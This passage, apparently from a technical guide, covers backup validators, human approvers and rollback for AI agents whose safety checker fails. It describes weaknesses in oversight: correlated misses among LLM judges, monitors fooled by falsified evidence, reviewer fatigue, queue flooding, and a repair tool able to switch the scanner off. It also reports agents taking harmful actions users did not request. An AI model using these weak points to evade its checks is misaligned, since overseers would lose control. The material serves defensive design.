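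A different type of model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper, faster models built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Let *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of harmful actions that two validators miss, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss when they check the same input:

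$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If each checker misses 10%, their joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × *ρ*. This is 1% if the checkers are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 10% if they always make the same mistakes (*ρ* = 1).

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checkers miss the same agent actions. Four language-model judges and a set of 174 fixed rules checked 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the 560. Both missed the same 29 actions (5.2%), compared with the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent, which is a correlation of about 0.43. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% would both miss about 4.9%, so adding the second would roughly halve the misses, whereas independent mistakes would cut them tenfold.

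The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang also reported how many independent checks would perform as well as each pair. Requests for human review count as misses in the table.

| Pair | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 1.22 to 1.32 |
| DeepSeek and a Claude or OpenAI model | 1.26 to 1.34 |
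| Fixed rules and a Claude or OpenAI model | 1.86 to 2.09 |

Changing the type of check made a large difference, while changing vendors made almost none. But the rules had an advantage, because their developers had tuned or patched them using two of the three sets of actions. On the third set, which covered areas such as cloud permissions and databases, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. On another team's collection of dangerous shell scripts, every checker missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and models were only about halfway to independence. Yang didn't test an attacker who adapts to the checks, and says the results don't establish independence even for the pairs in the last row.

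A better score for one checker doesn't necessarily improve the pair. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no more of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. An operator choosing a backup checker should therefore test it on actions the primary checker missed.

Checkers can also go wrong together because they rely on the same evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested monitors that approved payments after reading an invoice, the company's vendor record or the supplier's portal. False evidence in one source led only the monitors that read that source to approve a fraud. A rule requiring approvals based on at least two sources was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it blocked 0.9% of correct payments rather than 7.4%. Two validators that both read the report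 agent's summary of the report could miss the same customer names, so one of them should read the file itself.

### A second opinion and a substitute

All these results are for cases where both checkers are working. When the primary is down, how much their mistakes overlap no longer matters, and the share of harmful actions that get through is the share the backup misses. The table compares three possible backups for a primary that misses 10% of harmful actions.

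| Backup | Missed by both when both work | Missed by the backup when the primary is down |
|---|---|---|
| An identical copy of the primary | 10% | 10% |
| Another vendor's model that misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.43 | 4.9% | 10% |
| Fixed rules that miss 50%, with independent mistakes | 5% | 50% |

The copy is useless as a second opinion, but in an outage it judges just as well as the primary unless the same failure has disabled it too. The other vendor's model and the fixed rules are almost equally good second opinions, but when each works alone, the rules let through five times as much as the model. A company that chose its backup by how well it complements the primary could therefore find that it performs much worse than expected during an outage.

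The backups most likely to keep working during an outage, such as a small local model or rules inside the gateway, are often less accurate. Son's gateway let through nearly four times as many dangerous calls when it relied on its rules alone. But smaller models aren't always worse. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of detecting rogue agents, GPT-4.1-mini caught 85% of threats in time, while Claude Opus 4 caught 86% but cost 50 times as much. The operator has to measure a backup's accuracy because its size doesn't reliably predict it.

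That measurement applies only to the exact model version. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. Some of the difference may come from how Yang delivered the tasks. Yang also found that an older model had answered 50 of 112 batches sent to Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. A gateway should log that name, because a provider may substitute another model without the operator's knowledge.

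### What a backup should be allowed to approve

A weaker backup can still be useful if it approves fewer kinds of action than the primary. The expected-loss rule gives a rough limit. If *p* is the chance that an action is harmful and *m* is the share of harmful actions that the backup misses, letting it decide leaves an expected loss of about *pmL*. It should therefore approve an action only if:

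$$L < \frac{B}{pm}$$

With the earlier figures, one action in 1,000 is harmful and blocking an action costs 5 dollars. A validator that misses 10% of harmful actions can then approve actions with possible losses of up to 50,000 dollars, while one that misses 50% can approve them only up to 10,000 dollars. The report upload, with a possible loss of 50,000 dollars, is exactly at the first validator's limit and five times the second's. If someone may have caused the outage and *p* rises to 1 in 10, the second validator's limit falls to 100 dollars.

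The limit should also depend on the kind of action, because *m* depends on it too. Yang's rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the two familiar sets and 53% in the unfamiliar one. An action may match no dangerous pattern just because it is new, so during an outage, rules should approve only actions on a list of known safe ones, such as reading a file in the project folder.

A backup checker can have broader authority to deny than to approve. *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) models a scanner that tries a main server, then an older server, and finally a reduced scan on the user's own computer. The model assumes that the reduced scan never flags a harmless file but may miss a malicious one, so a detection is conclusive but a clean result is weak evidence. The gateway could block any report in which a similar scanner finds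 customer data, but hold the reports that the scanner passes.

Some agent designs already divide authority by risk. In *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026), a small local model decides routine cases, and a stronger model decides ambiguous or potentially high-impact ones. If the stronger model stopped responding, the local one could continue with the routine cases while the rest waited. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026) lets operators who don't have a range of models use simple rules as validators, such as a rule against switching off the last cell that serves emergency traffic. If no validator is available, the system must escalate high-risk and critical actions and notify an operator.

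For the report agent, a local backup could approve file reads and saved drafts, deny any upload in which it finds sensitive data, and hold every other upload. When the primary scanner recovers, the gateway can send it the actions that the backup approved to recheck. Rechecking can't undo a harmful action, but it gives the operator examples of what the backup missed.

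## Experiments on people who approve actions

When a fallback chain holds an upload for a person to approve, its safety depends on that person's judgment. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* described an experiment on how well people judge approval requests.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automatic reviewer, on the same commands.

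The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The published totals also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If they had replaced auto mode during an outage, they would have let through 86% of the dangerous commands instead of 11%. By the previous section's figures, a reviewer who misses 86% should decide only on actions with possible losses below about $5,800. That limit is lower than the one for fixed rules that miss half, and far too low to cover the report upload.

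The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even early on. Some of the decline may also be a selection effect, because people who click quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach 50.

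The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, and they might be more careful at work. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to support a new default setting. A gap of 75 percentage points probably wouldn't disappear in real projects, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a company's own trained reviewers would catch a bad upload.

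### Approvals in real projects

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are safe, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks. A better sign of whether users pay attention is that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. They may often reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read it.

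Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

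*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user's settings let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A few cases involved both problems. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

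Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear about more incidents and see more approval prompts.

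Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

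This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. People doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's rate of harm would look lower even if it were no safer.

### Why people miss rare dangers

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who look for weapons in luggage or tumours in X-rays. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become much less accurate when targets are rare. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did.

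Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during normal screening, where cancer is rare, than in that session.

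People miss items even more often when those items are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. These percentages don't transfer directly to approving shell commands, since reading a command is a different task from finding a shape in a picture, but an approver also has to stay alert through a long run of harmless items.

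The share of real problems among the sessions a person reviews depends on how those sessions are selected. Snowflake, a data-platform company, reviewed 610 of its own agent sessions that a detector had flagged as possibly dangerous. It confirmed 21 (3.4%) as real problems, classed two more as candidates, and marked 26 as needing more context. The other 561 were authorised work, such as security reviews and troubleshooting. Even if all 28 uncertain cases were real, 92% of the flags would have been false alarms. Snowflake cautions that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector chose the sessions. For the same reason, a person who reviewed every session would probably find real problems even less often.

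When the automatic reviewer goes down, the human reviewer has more actions to check, and a smaller share of them are dangerous. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's figures, the person goes from reviewing three actions an hour, all denied by the automatic reviewer, to reviewing 720, of which it would have denied only seven. That is about 1%, which is also how often targets appeared when people missed 30% of them in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment.

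### Taking over from automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited studies of vigilance and wrote that a person left to monitor an automated industrial plant, even a highly motivated one, can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

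Skills also fade without use. Someone who normally decides three unusual cases an hour gets little practice for an hour with 720 cases. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks context. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for this and would have to act on very little information.

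Research on self-driving cars has measured a much simpler kind of takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about drivers who must resume control when the automation reaches its limits. One analysis covered 520 cases, with mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers need far longer than average, so a fixed time limit based on the average is too short for them. Very long limits are also a problem, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

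Liang and colleagues measure how long a driver who can see the road takes to first deliberately steer or brake. A person who takes over from a report scanner will need more than a few seconds, because they have to find out what the agent was asked to do, what is in the file and where the file is going.

Claude Code goes back to manual approval after auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user therefore takes over just when the agent's requests have started to look risky. Users may do better here than the testers did, because repeated blocks are a warning and dangerous requests may no longer be rare, but Anthropic's experiment didn't cover this situation.

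### Experiments in which people did better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. The overreach was common, the prompts used plain language, and the session was too short for anyone to get very tired.

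A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had escalated, including all seven that went too far, and blocked 53.9% of them. Halving the number of prompts didn't help by itself, at least in such a short session. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action individually, but felt no less in control.

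Yan's measure is partly debatable. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved and many people would welcome. The results for reading bank transactions or private messages are more worrying.

People can also be good at stopping an agent that goes off course. In 14 of 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. However, they focused on the steps the agent took and noticed less of the rest of the page.

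The information in an approval prompt matters a great deal. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe actions. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the file contains raw invoice data, which the user had said not to send. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

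| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

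Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganised that information, may have made no difference to unsafe approvals, since the 95% interval for its effect ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people who saw a danger in every second request still approved about a quarter of the dangerous requests.

A clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface made people more confident and helped them find an agent's errors faster, but it didn't meaningfully improve their final judgments.

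Warnings have limits too. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that had been secretly compromised. Only 8.6% of those shown a static notice noticed a risk, compared with 20.0% of those shown a constant reminder and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert. Technical experts did no better than others. The interrupting alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% for search results, which are easy to check, but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel itinerary, which takes longer to check. Only 60 people received that alert, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

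### Designing the reviewer's task

People see fewer prompts if they approve a plan once instead of approving every command in it. The gateway then has to compare each action with the approved plan, because an agent whose scanner fails may add steps that nobody has seen. A sandbox also reduces prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction reported by Anthropic, but notes that this works only if the sandbox is configured correctly. "Always allow" buttons reduce prompts too, but they do so by extending trust to more actions.

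Operators should also decide clear cases in advance. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked every overreaching action in that category and none that the task needed, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A company might similarly ban its report agent from uploading to unknown destinations, so that reviewers see only uploads that could be legitimate.

**Enough context to decide.** For the unscanned report, the prompt should show the destination, the user's original instructions and the files that went into the report. It should also state that the scanner gave no verdict, because otherwise the reviewer may assume the report passed. Hossain and colleagues take such facts from recorded tool calls rather than the agent's own account, and they indicate when evidence is missing. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor a model's confidence could replace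 this kind of context, and it requires reviewers to give a reason for each decision. However, the median decision took twice as long with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt as with the short description, so a reviewer could clear only about half as many.

An operator can test reviewers by mixing requests known to be dangerous into the approval queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Students got better at finding these Ts when the researchers added 50 test displays, either spread out or in one block, and told them afterwards whether there had been a T. False alarms stayed rare. When people searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the tests. Reviewers whose test items all involve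 deleted files may therefore get no better at spotting leaks.

Airports already do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, but the evidence isn't all favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree on whether a second reader reduces the problem. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate it.

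An operator can run such a test safely with an agent by changing only the text of the prompt, as in Anthropic's experiment, so that neither answer runs the dangerous command. If a reviewer handles 60 actions an hour and 1% are dangerous, adding six test items an hour raises the share of dangerous-looking items to 10% and takes about a tenth of the reviewer's time. The operator can also use the results to estimate each reviewer's miss rate, which is an input to the expected-loss rule.

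**Rotation.** Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from studies of people watching for rare signals, so reviewers of varied requests may stay attentive for longer. Becker and colleagues suggest using test items to track a reviewer's performance and detect when they need a break. Rotating reviewers also gives more people recent practice, which helps when an outage sends them far more requests than usual.

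Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. For a report held for approval, that means letting the request expire and treating it as denied, which also spares the reviewer from approving it in a hurry. The time limit should be longer than the average review time, to allow for slow reviewers and difficult cases. An attacker can also flood a review queue to tire the reviewers, which Turan describes as an established tactic.

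Some actions deserve a person's full attention even when the automatic check is working. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Bainbridge found that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and a person with only a few important decisions a day has time to think about each one.

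## Prototype tests of automated repair and rollback

Software can do some of this work for people by repairing the scanner, limiting the agent or undoing what the agent did. A tool that does one of these well may not help with the others.

| Job | Usual methods | What it does for the report agent |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the validator | Restart it, return to an earlier version, add capacity | Lets the scanner check reports again |
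| Contain the agent | Pause it, withdraw its credentials, limit it to reading | Keeps reports from leaving while the scanner is down |
| Reverse effects | Restore a snapshot, run a compensating action | Cleans up after steps that went ahead unchecked or stopped halfway |

A system that fails closed sends no reports while the scanner is down, so it mostly needs the first job. A system that fails open needs all three, because restarting the scanner doesn't recall reports sent during the outage.

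Rollback is still rare in research on agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Restoring a broken service

Some of the most detailed evidence on automated repair comes from ordinary cloud services rather than safety checks. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of language-model agents that repair cloud software without human help. One agent detects the fault, one looks for its cause, one carries out a repair of up to 20 commands, and one undoes the repair if it makes things worse. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and they never run at the same time.

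STRATUS records the state of the system before each repair and compares its severity before and after:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w*s are weights. STRATUS keeps a repair if *μ* is no higher than before. In one worked example, severity rises from 15 to 22 while a service is off for an upgrade, then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. If the new software is faulty and severity ends at 30, STRATUS undoes the upgrade, and severity returns to 15.

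Rollback works only if every command can be undone, so STRATUS rejects or changes commands that can't be. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues compared three versions on 13 repair problems, all running GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 20 minutes |
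| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 14 minutes |

Failed repairs seem to have left the system harder to fix, so retrying helped little unless STRATUS rolled back each failed attempt first. The test covered only 13 problems, but retrying with rollback did much better than retrying without it.

A second test is less convincing. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the test's own reference agent. But in eight problems it took advantage of a quirk of the test that made the fault disappear when the failing component restarted. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. The quirk may explain nearly all nine successes.

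Fourteen minutes is far longer than the 30 seconds allowed for the upload decision, so repair has to run in the background while the gateway holds or blocks the report. In separate tests, STRATUS detected 90.6% of faults but found the root cause in only 34.6% of cases. Repair can still begin without a diagnosis, because restarting a component, reverting a recent change or moving work to a healthy machine can succeed even when the cause is unknown.

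### Containing the agent

An agent can do a lot in 14 minutes, so containment has to come before repair. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines containment with checks that use increasing amounts of computation. Fixed rules give each tool call a risk score from 0 to 1. The harness allows calls below 0.3, blocks those at 0.7 or above, and sends the rest to a language model for review. If the model is uncertain, it reviews the call again and judges whether the call resulted from the user's request or from instructions planted by an attacker.

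If the model finds an attack, the harness restores its latest snapshot and takes away one level of tools. It removes destructive tools first, then network access, running programs and finally writing, after which the agent can only read. The harness gives back one level after five safe actions in a row. Permissions expire after ten minutes or 50 uses of a tool, even if the software that should withdraw them has also failed.

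Lin and colleagues tested SAFEHARNESS with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 200 tasks, both without an attack and under five kinds of attack. In the simplest of three set-ups, with the model in non-thinking mode, SAFEHARNESS reduced unsafe behaviour from 51.2% to 28.7% of runs and barely changed the share of tasks with a meaningful response. In a set-up where a second agent criticised the first, the share with a meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9%.

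The results are for the whole system, and the rollback was not tested separately, so its contribution is unknown. The tools were simulated. GPT-4o-mini both reviewed actions during the runs and graded the runs afterwards. If it wrongly approved a harmful action as a reviewer, it could make the same mistake as a grader, which would make the system seem better than it was.

SAFEHARNESS responds to attacks, but an operator could use the same levels when verdicts stop arriving. Withdrawing only network access wouldn't secure the report, because a program the agent runs may still be able to send files. If the operator also withdrew program execution, the agent could still read and edit. The rule for returning tools would also need to change so that five unchecked actions don't count as safe.

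### Sagas

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, build on an older idea from databases. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into smaller steps and pairing each step with an action that compensates for it. They called the result a saga. If *T*<sub>1</sub> to *T*<sub>*k*</sub> succeed and the next step fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

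$$T_1,\; T_2,\; \dots,\; T_k,\; C_k,\; \dots,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car would cancel the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that if several agents work on the same data, undoing one agent's steps may also affect the others.

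Suppose the report agent locks a shared file, uploads the report and then fails to email the client a link. The saga deletes the uploaded file and releases the lock. Releasing the lock restores the earlier situation almost exactly, but deleting the file does not, because anyone who opened it still knows what it said and may have saved a copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) therefore classifies delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

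The operator can reduce the problem by putting the irreversible step last. The agent can lock the file, write the email and copy the report to an internal outbox while the scanner is down, because it can undo all of these. It doesn't start the upload until the scanner returns a verdict.

### Which actions can run before a verdict

Three classes are enough for most decisions about an unchecked action.

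| Class | Example | What remains after undoing it | Before a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a draft after saving a copy | Nothing | Can run |
| Compensable | Booking a refundable flight | A known cost, such as a fee | Can run within a budget |
| Irreversible | Uploading the report | Whatever the recipient has read | Must wait |

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action fully reversible. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must already have permission to restore it, and no outside party can have seen or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the others.

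The expected-loss rule shows why reversibility matters. Let *K* be the cost of undoing a harmful action, and *s* the probability that someone notices the harm and undoes it completely. Running the action before the check returns makes sense if:

$$p\,\big(sK + (1-s)L\big) < B$$

Suppose a database change could cause a $50,000 loss but costs $20 to reverse. With the earlier values of *p* (1 in 1,000) and *B* ($5), an undo that works 99% of the time reduces the expected cost of allowing the change from $50 to about 52 cents. Allowing the change is worthwhile only if the undo works at least 90% of the time. A report that somebody reads immediately can't be undone, so *s* is zero and the expected cost stays at $50. If someone may have caused the outage and *p* is 1 in 10, even the database change should wait, because its expected cost is about $52.

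The probability *s* includes noticing the harm, so once the validator recovers, it usually has to check the action. Without that later check, a reversible action is no safer than any other. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that operates websites and keeps its check even for reversible clicks, because there may be nothing later in the process to undo a mistake.

Few tools that change something seem to have effects that are easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry covers 536 tools, of which 203 change something. They rated 49 of these as restorable or compensable and 115 as irreversible, and the rest need a person or an outside process to recover. These ratings may be optimistic, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, 67 moved to a less recoverable class and 75 stayed the same.

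Sorting actions this way won't necessarily shorten the review queue either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs. It would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that required approval for every change. The policy caught all 29 harmful actions that they could trace in recordings of attacks, while the simple rule caught 18. That difference came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

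### Tests of undoing

RAC, a system by Perera and colleagues, logs every tool call. After an error, it retries, then looks for another tool, and finally compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Ordinary code controls this sequence, although a language model may help find alternatives and compensations.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent succeeded only if it cancelled the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC did this in two of three runs. SagaLLM, a rival system that plans the whole task in advance, did it in one, and two ordinary agents never did. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all four failed every time. Three runs per system are too few to rank them, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it, but using a more capable model didn't solve the problem by itself.

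If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous because RAC would then ignore the effects of an upload tool that has no matching delete tool. It would be safer to class such a tool as irreversible and block it until a verdict arrives.

Undoing an agent's edit can also erase later work by someone else. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the agent's snapshot. This returned the file to its original state but erased the second writer's work in all eight tests. An undo that restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit kept the later work, but left the agent's edit in place. Merging the changes worked in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

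They found similar problems elsewhere. Deleting a database table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the standard undo command removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's in place. These were small, deliberately chosen cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Undoing an edit also requires a backup. In all 12 tests where the software couldn't save a copy of the file first, it failed closed by withholding the edit.

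After a timeout, the agent may not know whether there is anything to undo. RAC logs each call before it starts, so there is at least a record to investigate. *UndoBench* (2026), a set of 36 workflows and 36 faults, tests recovery when no confirmation arrives.

### How repair makes things worse

Automated repair depends on error signals, which can be misleading. In STRATUS, a repair counts as finished when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and the components look healthy. A scanner that returns "allow" for every report would pass all three tests. The repair software should therefore send the scanner a harmless report and one full of fake bank details, and put it back into service only if both verdicts are right. Rollback has the same weakness. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes that rollback starts only after a visible error, so it can't catch a mistake that produces no visible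 error.

Restarts can prevent recovery too. If a scanner needs 60 seconds to load and the repair software restarts it after 30 seconds of silence, the scanner will never finish loading. The Finnish heaters that rebooted until they shut down were stuck in a similar loop. SagaLLM entered a different loop when Perera and colleagues removed its limits and gave it a task with a permanent fault. It made ten new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped.

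A cap on attempts prevents this. STRATUS stops after nine retries, and Perera and colleagues normally limited SagaLLM to three rounds of planning. An operator might allow the scanner three restarts an hour, with a longer wait before each, and restart one copy at a time so the repair can't take them all down at once. Automatic failover needs similar limits, since it has made at least one real outage worse.

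Going back to an earlier version may restore an old fault. Last month's scanner may run without errors but lack a rule added last week, so it responds but misses the reports that the new rule was meant to stop. Operators can avoid this by storing the policy separately from the software and reverting only the software. Snapshots of an agent's work have a similar problem. SAFEHARNESS takes a snapshot every three steps and returns to the latest one. If a harmful action gets through at step 5 and the reviewer recognises the attack at step 8, the snapshot from step 6 already contains the damage.

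Restoring the agent's own memory to a point before an upload creates another risk, because the agent then has no record of the upload and may repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its files together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. The harness should also keep its log of uploads where a rollback can't change it.

The repair tool may be the most powerful program in the system. Software that can restart, replace and reconfigure the scanner can also switch it off, so an attacker or a confused model that controls the tool doesn't need to get past the scanner. STRATUS limits this risk by giving its detection and diagnosis agents read-only access, but its repair agent has broad permissions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

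A repair account for the scanner needs permission to restart it and choose among approved versions, but not to edit the policy, read reports or approve uploads. The report agent shouldn't have access to this account, although it can be allowed to ask for help. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent's rollback tool accepts only a reason for the request and can't change anything directly.

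*Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorisation to undo an action. This is sensible because an instruction to delete an uploaded file could delete the wrong file. But if the authorisation depends on the validator that is down, the system can't clean up until the validator returns. To avoid this, an operator can approve a narrow undo step together with the original action, such as permission to delete that one file within the next hour.

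### Limited retries and a final stop

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail with a firm limit on retries. It repairs the agent's request rather than the check. Three reviewers, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for bad arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. The agent gets two guided retries before the guardrail issues a final block and alerts a person.

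Without the guardrail, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. Adding the guardrail turned 30 of those failures into successes, and 2 of the 429 scenarios the model had passed became failures. The guardrail raised the model's score by 5.7 points, while adding safety instructions to the prompt raised it by 0.4. ARGUS's guidance helped agents in much the same way as the guardrail.

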